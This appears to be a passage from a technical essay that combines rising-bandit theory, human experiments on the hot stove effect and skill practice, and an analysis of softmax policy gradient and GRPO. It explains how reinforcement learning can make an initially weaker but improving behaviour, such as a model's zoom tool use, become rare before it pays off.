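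Concavity rules out that late surge, but it doesn't make every problem solvable. Fiandri and colleagues show that any algorithm has regret of at least T/64 over T rounds on some concave problem, which is 100 over 6,400 rounds and 1,000 over 64,000. Their proof uses two problems that look identical for the first half of the possible uses and then have different best options.

The running example shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Another method could also start at 0.3 and gain 0.01 per use, but stop improving at 0.5. Its first 21 payoffs would match those of the practised method. A learner would discover the difference on use 22, and by then it would have lost 4.3 compared with using the direct method throughout. A learner that refused this risk would lose 11.7 if the method was the one that kept improving.

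So the important question is how early the curves separate. If two problems can look alike for at most T^β uses, with β below 1, the lower bound on regret without noise falls to T^β/32. Noisy rewards add a term of order T^(2/3). Fiandri and colleagues also give upper limits on the regret of R-ed-UCB, which depend on how fast the gains shrink. With noisy rewards, and leaving out logarithmic factors, they are:

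| Gain from the nth use | Regret grows no faster than |
|---|---|
| Shrinks exponentially, or like 1/n^c with c above 1.5 | T^(2/3) |
| Shrinks like 1/n^c with c above 1 and up to 1.5 | T^(1/c) |
| Shrinks like 1/n^c with c of 1 or less | T, so there is no useful guarantee |

If a reward rose the way airframe costs fell, with a = 0.32, its gains would shrink roughly like 1/n^1.32. That puts it in the middle row, so the algorithm would eventually do well, but only over a long run.

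Fiandri and colleagues also tested R-ed-UCB in simulations. In one, they designed two options so that the better one could be identified only after many uses. Most of the algorithms did well for about the first 20,000 rounds, often earning more per round than the best long-run plan. They then lost heavily, and R-ed-UCB did better than all of them over the longer run. On a less contrived problem with 15 options, R-ed-UCB lost a lot of reward during its early exploration and came second to an algorithm that discards old results. R-ed-UCB did best when the options were seven learning programs that classified film reviews.

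#### Choosing a method for later use

Regret counts the reward from every round. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Mussi, Montenegro et al., 2024) studies a goal closer to a model developer's. The learner has a fixed number of rounds to try the options, then must recommend the one that would give the highest reward if it had been chosen in every round. Rewards collected during those rounds don't count towards the learner's performance.

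Their algorithm makes two estimates of each option's eventual reward. The pessimistic estimate assumes that the reward will stay at its current level, and the optimistic one assumes that it will keep improving at its recent rate. After ten uses, the practised method yields a reward of 0.39. With a budget of 100, its pessimistic estimate would be 0.39 and its optimistic one would exceed 1, the highest possible reward. The direct method's 0.6 lies between them, so ten uses are not enough to determine which method is better. Mussi and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large budget is necessary, so a short trial is not enough even if the reward lost during practice is ignored.

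Language models fit the rested model only loosely. In the rested model, a learner's skill at an option changes only when it chooses that option. But all of a language model's behaviours depend on the same parameters, so training on direct answers might shrink the practice deficit by making the model better at reading crops, or increase it by making the model worse at requesting them. Which effect is more common can't be determined from the mathematics.

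### How low expectations prevent practice

A learner that expects no improvement may never practise enough to find out that it was wrong. Zhu and Zhao model this in *A Rational Model of Growth Mindset Theory* to explain why people who believe ability can grow tend to persist longer.

At each step, their learner either cultivates a skill or harvests it. Cultivating gives no reward but raises the skill by one level with probability m, which they call the skill's *malleability*. Harvesting leaves the skill level unchanged and gives a reward of R + wi, where i is the current level, R is the reward at level zero and w is the extra reward per level.

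With D steps left and a current harvest payoff of R_t, a learner that cultivates for d steps and harvests for the rest expects to earn

(D − d) × (R_t + wmd)

More cultivation raises the payoff from each harvest but leaves fewer steps for harvesting. The total is highest at the switch point

d = D/2 − R_t / (2wm)

rounded to a whole number and kept between 0 and D. A learner should cultivate for longer if it has more time, if the skill is easier to improve or if each level is worth more. It should cultivate for less time if it can already earn a lot by harvesting.

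The learner doesn't know m, so it starts with a prior and plugs its current estimate of m into the formula. If the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, the estimate after x successes in n attempts at cultivation is (α + x) / (α + β + n). Harvesting doesn't change x or n, so it doesn't change the estimate.

In Zhu and Zhao's main simulations, the learner has 45 steps and two skills. The easy one pays 68 at first and 5 more per level. The challenging one pays 34 and 10 more per level. Their formula gives these plans at the first step:

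| Initial estimate of m | Easy skill: steps of cultivation, expected total | Challenging skill: steps of cultivation, expected total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0, 3,060 | 17, 2,380 | Harvest the easy skill |
| 0.5 | 9, 3,258 | 19, 3,354 | Cultivate the challenging skill |
| 0.7 | 13, 3,632 | 20, 4,350 | Cultivate the challenging skill |

The pessimist in the first row starts harvesting at once, so it gets no evidence that its estimate of m is wrong. If the true value is 0.7, it earns 3,060 when it could have expected about 4,350. The optimist in the last row practises, so it finds out if its estimate was too high. In the simulations with a true m of 0.5, learners whose initial estimates were too high moved them substantially towards the true value, while learners whose estimates were too low by the same amount hardly changed them.

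However, an optimist can earn less than a pessimist. If m is really 0.3, 20 steps of cultivating the challenging skill followed by 25 of harvesting would earn about 2,350 on average, compared with the pessimist's 3,060. The optimist can limit this loss by changing its plan as evidence comes in, but when Zhu and Zhao simulated skills that were hard to improve, optimistic learners still earned less than pessimistic ones.

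The prior matters most when circumstances don't strongly favour either skill. When they do, optimists and pessimists make the same choice. Both harvest the easy skill if time is short, improvement is worth little or harvesting already gives a high reward. With 80 steps instead of 45, even the learner with an estimate of 0.3 would start on the challenging skill, since it would expect 6,256 from that skill and about 5,890 from the easy one.

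Zhu and Zhao call their learner rational, but it treats its current estimate of m as correct and ignores what a trial would teach it. Denrell and Le Mens's optimal learner values that information, so it would sometimes try a skill that Zhu and Zhao's learner would pass over. Zhu and Zhao's model also separates practising from earning, whereas a musician who plays a song, or a language model that completes a rollout in training, can do both at once. A policy contains no explicit estimate of how much a behaviour will improve. The nearest equivalent is probably the behaviour's starting probability, because a model that rarely tries something gets little evidence about how good that behaviour could become.

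### A test for a learning trap

A *learning trap* is a case in which a learner drops a behaviour that would have overtaken its rival within the available training. Training has caused one only if four things are true:

1. **The behaviour earns less at first.** The comparison should use the same tasks and enough attempts to rule out bad luck. If the behaviour was competitive from the start, its decline is a case of the hot stove effect.
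2. **Ordinary training reduces it.** Some behaviours start badly and survive anyway, because the model keeps trying them often enough to improve.
3. **Sustained practice makes it overtake its rival.** A second run, from the same starting model, has to keep the behaviour in use for long enough to measure its curve. The rival should get equal practice, or the behaviour may seem to win only because the direct method has been neglected. A behaviour that never overtakes within the budget is either permanently costly or too slow to learn with the training available.
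4. **The final result is better for it.** The finished model from the second run should outperform the finished model from the ordinary run after the same amount of training. Keeping one behaviour alive could make the model worse at others, and the whole model might then be no better even though the behaviour itself had improved.

A model can also become more accurate without getting better at using its tool. To find out whether this has happened, developers need to test the finished model with and without the tool.

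## Experiments on how people choose and abandon options

In an experiment, psychologists set the payoffs, so they know which option is better and can see whether people wrongly give it up. In a typical task, someone presses one of two unmarked buttons hundreds of times and learns from the results what each one pays. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) describes two versions. With *partial feedback*, people see only the payoff of the button they pressed. With *full feedback*, they also see what the other button would have paid, but don't receive it.

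Comparing the two versions tests the hot stove effect. If people avoid a risky option partly because they have stopped learning about it, they should choose it more often when they can see its payoffs without pressing it.

### Showing people the payoffs they missed

The simplest comparison is in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022). In one part of the study, 164 people chose 100 times between a sure 250 points and an even chance of 500 or nothing. The two options had the same average payoff, as in Denrell and March's model. People chose the risky option 38% of the time with partial feedback and 44% with full feedback. The hot stove effect predicts a difference in this direction, but the paper doesn't report a separate significance test for it. Even with full feedback, people chose the risky option less than half the time,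 so unseen payoffs can't explain all of their caution.

Yechiam and Busemeyer (2006), in *The effect of foregone payoffs on underweighting small probability events*, found a larger difference. They gave 80 students 400 choices between a safe button, which nearly always cost 2 cents, and a risky one, which usually cost 1 cent but occasionally far more. For some students the large loss was 30 cents, one time in 20, and for others 300 cents, one time in 200. Half of the students also saw the other button's result every second round. Their risky choices fell only from 67% in the first 50 rounds to 64% in the last 50, compared with a fall from 65% to 40% among the other students. The difference was clearest with the 300-cent loss, and was not significant on its own with the 30-cent one.

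But the risky button was the worse choice here, costing about 2.5 cents per press on average compared with about 2.0 for the safe one, so the students who came to avoid it were right. In the 300-cent version, the students who saw both results lost the most money, $9.58 on average, compared with $9.04 for those who saw only their own. They had also seen the 300-cent loss more often. Yechiam and Busemeyer attribute this to people responding to what happens most of the time, since the extra results kept showing these students that the risky button usually cost less. The experiment therefore shows that unseen payoffs affect risk taking, but it doesn't isolate the hot stove effect.

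Seeing both payoffs seems to have less effect when bad outcomes are common. Yechiam and Busemeyer describe an earlier experiment in which seeing both payoffs changed choices by only about 5%, which was not significant. In another, with 100 buttons, it raised risky choices from 41% to 53% over the first 100 rounds, but after that both groups chose risky buttons about half the time.

#### The hot stove effect and small samples

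People also tend to judge an option by a few recent results, which usually don't include its rare outcomes. This tendency can hide or mimic the hot stove effect, depending on which outcome is rare. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, compared the two using a choice between a sure 3 points and an 80% chance of 4, which averages 3.2. Relying on small samples favours the gamble because most small samples contain few zeros, whereas the hot stove effect works against it because a zero may put people off trying again.

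In an earlier study by Barron and Erev, 48 people chose this gamble 63% of the time, which suggested that small samples mattered more. Fujikawa's 42 students, who saw only the payoffs they received, chose it 48% of the time over 400 rounds. He concluded that the two tendencies were about equally important and roughly cancelled out. When the gamble was a 10% chance of 32 points, both tendencies favoured the sure 3 points, and his students chose it only 22% of the time, compared with 28% in the earlier study.

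Fujikawa didn't vary the feedback, so his conclusion depends on comparing students in different studies. His students also differed widely. In the first problem, one chose the better option every time, three tried it once in 400 rounds and two never tried it. The three who tried it once may have been put off by a bad result, as the hot stove effect predicts, but Fujikawa doesn't report what their single tries paid. The effect can't explain the two who never tried the option, because they had no bad result from it to react to.

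*The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives* tests a less obvious prediction, that people will rate a new option above an older one with the same payoffs. This should happen if unlucky options keep their bad reputations, because an older option has had more opportunity to acquire one. Two experiments, with 769 and 805 participants, supported the prediction. Denrell and March argued that learning from experience works against novelty, but they were considering new options that at first look worse than they are. When old and new options are equally good and equally variable, the bias can work against the old one.

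Evidence for the basic effect in people is still mixed. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, say it has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. Their own experiment produced a related mistake without any bad luck.

### Avoiding good options without bad luck

Rich and Gureckis had 101 people play beekeepers who decided whether to harvest honey from a series of hives. The bees differed in four features, such as the number of legs and whether the body was striped or spotted. Bees with one combination of two of these features, a quarter of all varieties, always stung, which cost the player 10 cents. The rest always gave honey worth 2 cents. One group learned whether a hive was dangerous only if they harvested from it, while the other group found out either way.

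Suppose the dangerous bees are the spotted ones with six legs. Someone who pays attention only to legs will find that six-legged bees sting half the time. Harvesting from all of them would lose 4 cents per hive on average, so she sensibly avoids them and never finds out that the striped six-legged ones are harmless. Her mistake came from treating two varieties as one and then avoiding both, even though no single variety ever gave a misleading result.

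After 64 hives, everyone took a test without feedback. The people who had seen every result chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for those who had seen only the results of their own harvests. The second group's lower accuracy could simply reflect having less information, so to check whether they had settled on too simple a rule, Rich and Gureckis measured how closely each person's choices matched the better of the two relevant one-feature rules. Someone who followed the correct rule perfectly would have matched the one-feature rule 75% of the time. The average was 74% for people who had seen every result and 83% for those who had not, so the second group did lean towards the simpler rule. They did not earn significantly less on the test, partly because a few people in the other group harvested almost everything and kept getting stung.

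Rich and Gureckis also ran simulations to separate the effect of how much information a learner gets from the effect of how it gets that information. A standard model of human category learning kept avoiding good hives only if it could learn to ignore features and saw no results except those of its own harvests. When they gave it the same number of results from randomly chosen hives, the bias disappeared. The human experiment had no group that saw results from randomly chosen hives, so the evidence that selective sampling matters more than scarce information comes from the model.

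### When an option improves on its own

In all these tasks the options stayed the same. The main part of Konstantinidis and colleagues' study, which had 525 participants in all, tested what happens when a poor option becomes a good one. People chose 100 times between a sure 250 points and a risky option that paid either 500 or nothing. The chance of 500 rose by one percentage point per round for some people, from 1% to 100%, and fell from 100% at the same rate for others. In both cases the better option changed halfway through. The table gives the share of second-half choices that went to the new better option.

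| | Partial feedback | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Risky option improved | 44% | 52% |
| Risky option worsened | 67% | 64% |

With partial feedback, people adapted much less well to an improvement than to a decline, as the hot stove effect predicts. Full feedback lets people see the risky option's results without choosing it, but it only narrowed the gap from 23 percentage points to 12. Even with full feedback, people facing the improving option didn't choose it more than half the time until about round 75, when it was already giving 375 points on average.

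Failing to notice the change doesn't seem to explain the rest. Konstantinidis and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether one option had been better early on and worse later. Among participants who had noticed a change, those with the worsening option still did better than those with the improving one.

A more likely explanation is that people dislike giving up a sure payoff. Konstantinidis and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment that replaced the sure 250 points with a constant 50% chance of 500. People in the earlier experiment adapted to improvements and declines about equally well. This fits risk aversion, but the researchers point out that two options with the same possible payoffs may also be harder to tell apart.

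Memory probably matters too. Konstantinidis and colleagues fitted learning models to each person's choices and found that people who gave more weight to recent payoffs adapted better in both directions. But this habit is a disadvantage when the options are stable, because one unlucky payoff changes a person's opinion more. Avrahami, Kareev and Fiedler (2016), in *The dynamics of choice in a changing world*, also found that full and partial feedback led to different patterns of choice among 427 people when the options' values changed several times without warning.

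The risky option in these experiments improved regardless of which button people pressed, which makes the task a restless rising bandit. People who avoided the option missed information about it, but no practice. A skill improves with practice, so even full feedback would show someone who avoided it only how well an unpractised attempt would have gone.

### Skills that grow only with use

*Skilled Bandits* (Hotaling, Navarro and Newell, 2018) tested the rested version. Participants played five games, each with 50 choices among four "skills" whose payoffs grew only with use, at different rates and to different levels. The four growth patterns were the same in every game, but the buttons changed places each time.

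In the first experiment, most of the 201 participants found the best skill within the first game. They also learned from one game to the next, with their last switch between skills coming on average at about choice 30 in the first game and choice 17 in the fifth. Half of the participants had read a warning that some skills are quick to learn but end up less rewarding than slower ones. The warning made almost no difference to scores, which averaged 2,055 points with it and 2,052 without. Scores could range from 1,400 to 2,600, so not everyone played nearly perfectly.

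So people don't always fall into a competency trap when options improve with practice. But the best skill in this experiment improved quickly and reached a high level, so people could probably see some of its promise early on. A skill that improved slowly at first but eventually became the best would have been a harder test.

The second experiment, with 198 people, made early results less useful for identifying the best skill. For the first ten uses, the best skill was almost indistinguishable from a lure, a skill that then stopped improving. Participants chose one of these two 85% of the time and mostly avoided the two clearly bad skills, but they often chose the lure more than any other skill.

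Staying with the lure was sometimes the right choice by the time it levelled off. Someone who had already spent many of her 50 choices on it would have had to start the best skill from the beginning, with few choices left to benefit from it. Hotaling and colleagues suggest that some people understood the difference between the two skills but couldn't tell which was which until it was too late to switch. The mathematical limits on rising bandits come from the same problem. The warning helped slightly in this experiment.

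In the third experiment, with 300 people, each choice improved one skill and set the others back by one step, though never below their starting level. Average scores were lower than in the second experiment, at 2,089 points compared with 2,353. At first people struggled to find the good skills, because switching back and forth prevented them from seeing what steady practice could achieve. By the fifth game they had learned to test one skill several times in a row. Their average run of identical choices early in a game rose from 2.6 to 6.3, and their scores became similar to those in the second experiment.

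Hotaling and colleagues found that a model with separate stages described these choices better than simple reinforcement learning models did. In the staged model, people try each skill about three times and then settle on the one with the highest average. Some keep checking whether that skill is still improving, and move to the runner-up if it stops.

### Giving up touch-typing

In these games, buttons stand for skills, but people also abandon real skills that start slowly. In *Melioration and the Transition from Touch-Typing Training to Everyday Use*, Yechiam, Erev and colleagues (2003) taught touch-typing to 22 students. The students began at about 18 words a minute while looking at the keys and 8 without looking. After roughly eight hours of lessons, they had matched their old speed on a short text they typed repeatedly. They then spent six hours typing their own homework.

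In the control group, the students for whom looking at the keys had the biggest initial advantage tended to improve least at touch-typing during the homework phase (a correlation of −0.63). There was no such relationship during the lessons, when the students practised on meaningless strings of letters. Yechiam and colleagues infer that those with the biggest initial advantage went back to looking at the keys once they could type as they liked. They call this *melioration*, which means choosing whatever currently gives the better return and giving too little weight to later benefits. But the correlation comes from only ten people, and the researchers did not record where they looked.

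The other students had an extra task while typing their homework. A blue square occasionally flashed on the screen, and the screen went dark unless they pressed a particular key within two seconds. Someone looking at the keyboard was likely to miss the square, so the old method became less convenient. In this group, a large initial gap was no longer associated with less improvement. These students averaged 30.3 words a minute by the end, compared with 27.1 in the control group. Two weeks later the averages were 28.2 and 23.3.

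Going back to looking at the keys may have been reasonable in the short run. When the students touch-typed an unfamiliar text two weeks later, they averaged 14 words a minute, which was slower than they had typed at the start while looking. The texts were different, so this is a rough comparison, but it suggests that most students had not yet gained from switching. With far more practice, touch-typing would probably have become the faster method. Yechiam and colleagues cite average speeds of 60 to 70 words a minute for trained touch-typists and about 30 to 40 for very experienced typists who look at the keys.

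They also cite a study of schoolchildren that fits the competency trap more directly. After a six-week course, 45% of sixth graders began to touch-type, compared with 24% of seventh graders who had already taken a computer course and so had practised typing in their own way. The two groups may have differed in other respects.

This is the closest human case to an initially costly behaviour, but it doesn't establish a learning trap. The experiment was too short to show whether touch-typing would overtake the old method in everyday work.

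### Expecting too little improvement

People may also give up because they don't expect to get much better. In *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011) asked 48 people to trace stars while watching their hands in a mirror. The participants predicted how many stars they would complete in each of four five-minute rounds, first after reading the instructions and again after a two-minute try. Their pay depended partly on how accurate their predictions were.

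| | Stars in round 1 | Stars in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted before trying | 8.54 | 13.65 |
| Predicted after a two-minute try | 4.60 | 7.94 |
| Completed | 5.81 | 17.25 |

Before trying, people overestimated how well they would do at the start. After the short try, they underestimated it, and they became even more pessimistic about how fast they would improve. They expected to gain about three stars between the first round and the last, but gained more than eleven.

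Warning people about this error didn't remove it. In a second mirror-tracing experiment, Billeter and colleagues told 25 students that people usually do better than they predict after a first try. Reminding the students of this after their own first try raised their average prediction for the last round only from 9.36 stars to 9.52, but they completed 24.20 on average. A similar warning had no detectable effect on how accurately people predicted their speed at folding T-shirts.

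The pessimism may affect what people are willing to learn. In another of the six experiments, 33 students said how much an unfamiliar keyboard layout was worth to them, under rules that gave them a reason to answer honestly. On average, they valued it at $8.30 before trying it and $6.58 after one round of typing. But they may just have disliked the keyboard, and nobody had to decide whether to keep practising.

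In the mirror-tracing task, predictions had become fairly accurate by the final round, so people who keep practising find out that they were too pessimistic. Someone who stops after the first try doesn't learn this, much like the pessimistic learner in Zhu and Zhao's model.

### What carries over to machine learning

These experiments bear on overseeable behaviour only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for sampling, since a model in training also learns only from what it tries and generalises from one case to others. A model whose zooms often fail on crowded street scenes might therefore zoom less on simpler pictures where zooming would help, just as the beekeepers avoided harmless bees that resembled dangerous ones. In Rich and Gureckis's simulations, a fairly simple learning program made the same mistake, which makes this more plausible but doesn't show how often it would happen in a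 language model.

Other causes of the human results may have no equivalent in reinforcement learning. Rewarding right answers gives a risk-averse learner no guaranteed payoff to prefer, so the reluctance that people still showed under full feedback may be specific to them. A policy also doesn't quit after two minutes because it expects poor results. The touch-typing result may apply better, because it requires only that a learner favour whatever currently works best.

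Hotaling and colleagues' participants knew that they were developing skills, could see how many choices they had left and remembered growth patterns from earlier games. They could also try one skill several times in a row to see whether it improved. An ordinary policy update involves none of this, so people's success at finding skills that grow with use is weak evidence that reinforcement learning would find them too.

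## How policy updates make a behaviour rare

Each training update shifts a policy's probabilities only a little. A model with two methods shows how such updates can make an improving behaviour rare before the policy has practised it enough.

### Two methods and one probability

Suppose a policy answers each question using a checkable method, such as zooming in, with probability p, and otherwise uses a direct method. Training adjusts p by changing the *log-odds* x = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and negative when p is lower. A policy that converts unrestricted numbers like x into probabilities this way is called a *softmax* policy. Language models choose tokens by the same rule.

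If the two methods earn average rewards of C (checkable) and D (direct), the policy earns pC + (1 − p)D on average. *Policy gradient* methods, the family to which GRPO belongs, change x in proportion to how much a small increase in x would raise that average. A small increase in x raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dx/dt = r × p(1 − p) × (C − D)

Here r is the learning rate (earlier it stood for the gain per use), and one unit of time is one attempt. The last factor is the reward gap, which is negative while the checkable method earns less reward than the alternative. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, derives the same rule for a policy with a separate number for each method. Each update then changes both numbers, so r equals twice his learning rate.

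The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. A policy that rarely tries a method gets few results from it, so a rare method declines and recovers slowly.

Now let the checkable method improve with use. The policy uses it in a fraction p of its attempts, so practice, n, grows at rate p. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the change in x per use:

dx/dn = r × (1 − p) × gap(n)

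Since 1 − p equals 1 / (1 + e^x), this rearranges to (1 + e^x) dx = r × gap(n) dn. Adding up both sides from the start of training gives

x + e^x = its starting value + r × accumulated reward gap

The accumulated gap reaches its minimum, the negative of the practice deficit, when the two methods draw level. How rare the method becomes therefore depends on its starting probability, the learning rate and the practice deficit. A large gap that closes quickly lowers the method's probability as much as a small one that closes slowly, if the deficits are equal. Once the method is rare, e^x is close to zero, so each further unit of r × deficit cuts its probability by about 63%.

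Suppose a policy starts at p = 0.5, where x = 0 and x + e^x = 1. The checkable method starts 0.3 behind, and the gap closes linearly over 400 uses, so the practice deficit is 0.3 × 400 / 2 = 60. With r = 0.1, x + e^x falls by 0.1 × 60 = 6, from 1 to −5, by the time the gap closes. At that point x is about −5.007 and p is about 0.0066.

| Learning rate r | p when the methods draw level | Groups of eight with no checkable attempt | Attempts needed to draw level |
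|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.332 | 4% | about 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.107 | 40% | about 2,200 |
| 0.1 | 0.0066 | 95% | about 22,000 |

A policy that held p at 0.5 would need only 800 attempts. Doubling the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.1 makes the wait ten times longer, because the early bad results change the policy more and it then rarely produces the behaviour.

The method becomes even rarer if the model uses it less often at the start. With r = 0.1 and the same deficit, it would fall to about one attempt in 1,260 from p = 0.2, which is roughly Qwen2.5-VL's rate of tool use before training.

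The gap, the learning rates and the 400 uses are invented, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and don't predict what happens in any real model. The calculation also assumes that there is one kind of question, that the direct method never improves, that skill depends only on the number of uses, and that the policy follows the average update exactly. It leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for right-or-wrong rewards, so including this step would roughly double r or more.

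### Why a temporary decline can become final

In this smooth model the decline always ends, because p never reaches zero. The checkable method therefore keeps getting practice until it overtakes its rival, and the same rule then raises p. If the method kept improving at the same rate, p would be back at 0.5 after 800 uses, when the extra reward had offset the earlier shortfall. That would take about 4,500 attempts with r = 0.05 and about 44,000 with r = 0.1.

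But training runs end, and after 10,000 attempts with r = 0.1, the policy would be using the checkable method less than 1% of the time, and the method would still be about 0.07 behind. Developers who looked only at the finished model would see a rare, slightly worse method and couldn't tell it from one that would always be worse.

When p is 0.0066, 95% of groups of eight contain no checkable attempt. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so if all eight rollouts use the direct method, the update in this two-method model leaves x unchanged. All the evidence about the checkable method therefore comes from the other 5% of groups, nearly all of which contain just one checkable attempt. If that attempt fails, p drops further.

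Real models have many ways of answering, and this adds another pressure. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, show that correct solutions missing from a group can lose probability even while correct solutions as a whole gain it. Probabilities must add up to one, so when training raises the correct answers it happened to sample, the others can shrink. The chance that a group changes the policy without containing a single correct example of some rare behaviour is

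(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

where N is the group size, μ is the chance that a rollout is correct, and τ is the chance that it is correct and uses the behaviour. The first term is the chance of no correct example. The other two remove groups in which every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong, since those give no signal.

If every question had the average rates that Su and colleagues measured before training, μ would be about 44% and about 4.7% of rollouts would contain a correct zoom. The formula gives 44% for groups of two, 67% for groups of eight and 21% for groups of 32. Groups of eight, a common size in practice, do worst because groups of two often give no signal and groups of 32 usually include a correct zoom.

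A policy can also get stuck failing at almost everything. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 training steps and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit. During the collapse, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from, and the paper suggests that a state in which nearly everything fails sustains itself. The model lost its ability to answer at all, rather than replacing one method with another, but the run shows that training can fail to undo a collapse once successes are too rare.

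### Noise and the hot stove effect

In the cases so far, the checkable method declined because it was worse at first. Noise from small groups can also eliminate a method that was competitive from the start, which is the hot stove effect in the strict sense.

If both methods earn the same reward, the smooth model keeps p at 0.5, but sampled updates push it up and down at random. In Lattimore's equations, the typical push is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so it is a fifth as large at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5, and covering the same distance takes about 25 times as long. The policy therefore drifts away from an even split fairly quickly but returns from an extreme slowly. From an even start, the direct method is as likely to become rare as the checkable one. The checkable method is more likely to become rare if it starts as the less common one.

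In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues measured how often bad luck makes a learner do worse than choosing at random. Their learner chose between two options that each gave a reward of +1 or −1, averaging 0.1 for one option and 0 for the other. They ran 10,000 simulations of 20,000 choices at each learning rate.

| Learning rate, as a multiple of the reward gap | Runs worse than random choice |
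|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 15.5% |

At the higher rates, most runs either succeeded or clearly failed. In the failures, the learner kept neglecting the better option.

Baudry and colleagues also prove that there is a threshold, close to the reward gap, below which the total reward a learner gives up grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices it makes. Above the threshold, this total grows much faster on some problems. Their proof uses a set-up much like Denrell and March's, in which a worse option always pays 0 and a better one pays +1 or −1. A streak of early losses can make the learner so unlikely to choose the better option that, more likely than not, it never tries it again before the run ends.

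Keeping the learning rate below this threshold is hard when a method is improving. Just after the method catches up with the direct one, its lead is close to zero, so any fixed learning rate exceeds it. This suggests that a method is especially vulnerable to bad luck just as it starts to be worthwhile, when it is also likely to be rare, although this is an inference because the theorem covers only fixed rewards.

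#### Equally good methods don't stay equally common

With more than two options, a method can fall further behind another that is no better, even without bad luck. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) points out that when two options are tied and there is a worse one to displace, the average update favours whichever of the two is already more common. Suppose a policy uses one good method in 40% of its attempts, another equally good one in 20%, and a bad one in the remaining 40%. An update raises a method's underlying number in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average. Both good methods have the same advantage, so the first one's number rises twice as fast and its lead grows.

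Lattimore shows how serious this can become when noise is added, using an example in which two options are almost equally good and many others are far worse. As the bad options lose probability, the two good ones gain it, and a small lucky lead for either grows quickly. By the time the bad options are negligible, one of the good ones has nearly all the probability. Unless the learning rate is tiny, on the order of the square of the gap between the best two, policy gradient effectively chooses between them at random.

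A language model starting reinforcement learning may be in a similar position, because it has many poor ways of answering and a few good ones. A checkable method as good as direct answers but less common could then fall behind simply because training was removing worse behaviour. Lattimore's proof concerns a simplified continuous-time process with separate options, so it shows only that the mechanism is possible. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) proves that a sufficiently small learning rate avoids such losses with ordinary step-by-step updates, and calls this requirement "disappointing".

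### What the convergence theorems guarantee

These failures are compatible with known convergence proofs. For options with fixed average rewards and no ties, Mei and colleagues proved that, with a small enough constant learning rate, the probability that softmax policy gradient chooses the best option approaches 1. The expected shortfall after t steps is at most some constant divided by t. A follow-up, *Small steps no more* (2025), extends the convergence result to any constant learning rate.

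The key step in both proofs shows that the policy never entirely stops exploring. As the policy concentrates on one option, its updates shrink, so the probability of choosing something else falls no faster than about 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so the policy tries alternatives infinitely often.

A method used "infinitely often" can still be used very rarely. Suppose the checkable method in the two-method model never improved and stayed 0.3 behind. With r = 0.1, the policy would use it about 137 times in its first 1,000 attempts, then only about 240 times in the next 999,000. Using it so rarely is sensible if it will always be worse, but a method that needs several hundred uses to become competitive would take a long time to get them.

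The theorems don't guarantee that the wait will be short enough to be practical. The constant in Mei and colleagues' bound becomes very large if the best option's probability ever gets very small. They also construct a problem in which the expected shortfall stays above 90% of the reward gap for a time inversely proportional to the best option's starting probability. In their simulations with ten options, a best option that started with a probability of 2% or 3% eventually won, but only after a long period of little progress. *Small steps no more* reports ten simulations of a million steps at each of four learning rates. Every run at the two lower rates succeeded, but one run at the second-highest rate and three at the highest were still stuck on a worse option at the end.

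#### The effect of the baseline

The baseline is usually there to make updates less noisy, but Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *Beyond variance reduction* that it can also determine whether a learner ever finds the best option. They studied *natural policy gradient*, a variant that divides the update for an attempt by the probability of the option chosen. One option gave a reward of 1 and the other gave 0. With a baseline of −1, both rewards count as better than expected, so whichever option the learner picks becomes more likely. Chung and colleagues call this behaviour "committal". They ran the learner 100 times at each of three step sizes, and it ended on the option with no reward in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. They also prove that the learner can keep choosing that option forever.

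A higher baseline makes a learner less likely to repeat choices that gave poor results, because those results then count as worse than expected. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the policy's current expected reward restores convergence for natural policy gradient. GRPO's group mean estimates this expected reward, and unlike natural policy gradient, GRPO doesn't divide by the probability of the chosen option, so this convergence failure is probably not the main danger for language models.

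Even a sensible baseline can slow the recovery of a rare behaviour. When Mei and colleagues started the best option at a low probability, subtracting the average of past rewards made their learner slower to find it. The learner nearly always chose a worse option, so the baseline settled close to that option's reward. Choosing the best option then scored only slightly above the baseline, which raised its probability less than if there had been no baseline.

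#### Why improving options fall outside the theorems

All these guarantees assume that each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution. If a method improves with use, the best option at the start of training may not be the best one later, and when this changes depends on the policy's own choices. A theorem about convergence to the best fixed option can't be used to determine which of the two the policy should reach. The smooth model suggests that the policy would still find the improving method eventually, because the policy never stops trying it, but these theorems don't prove this or bound how long it would take.

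### When methods share parameters

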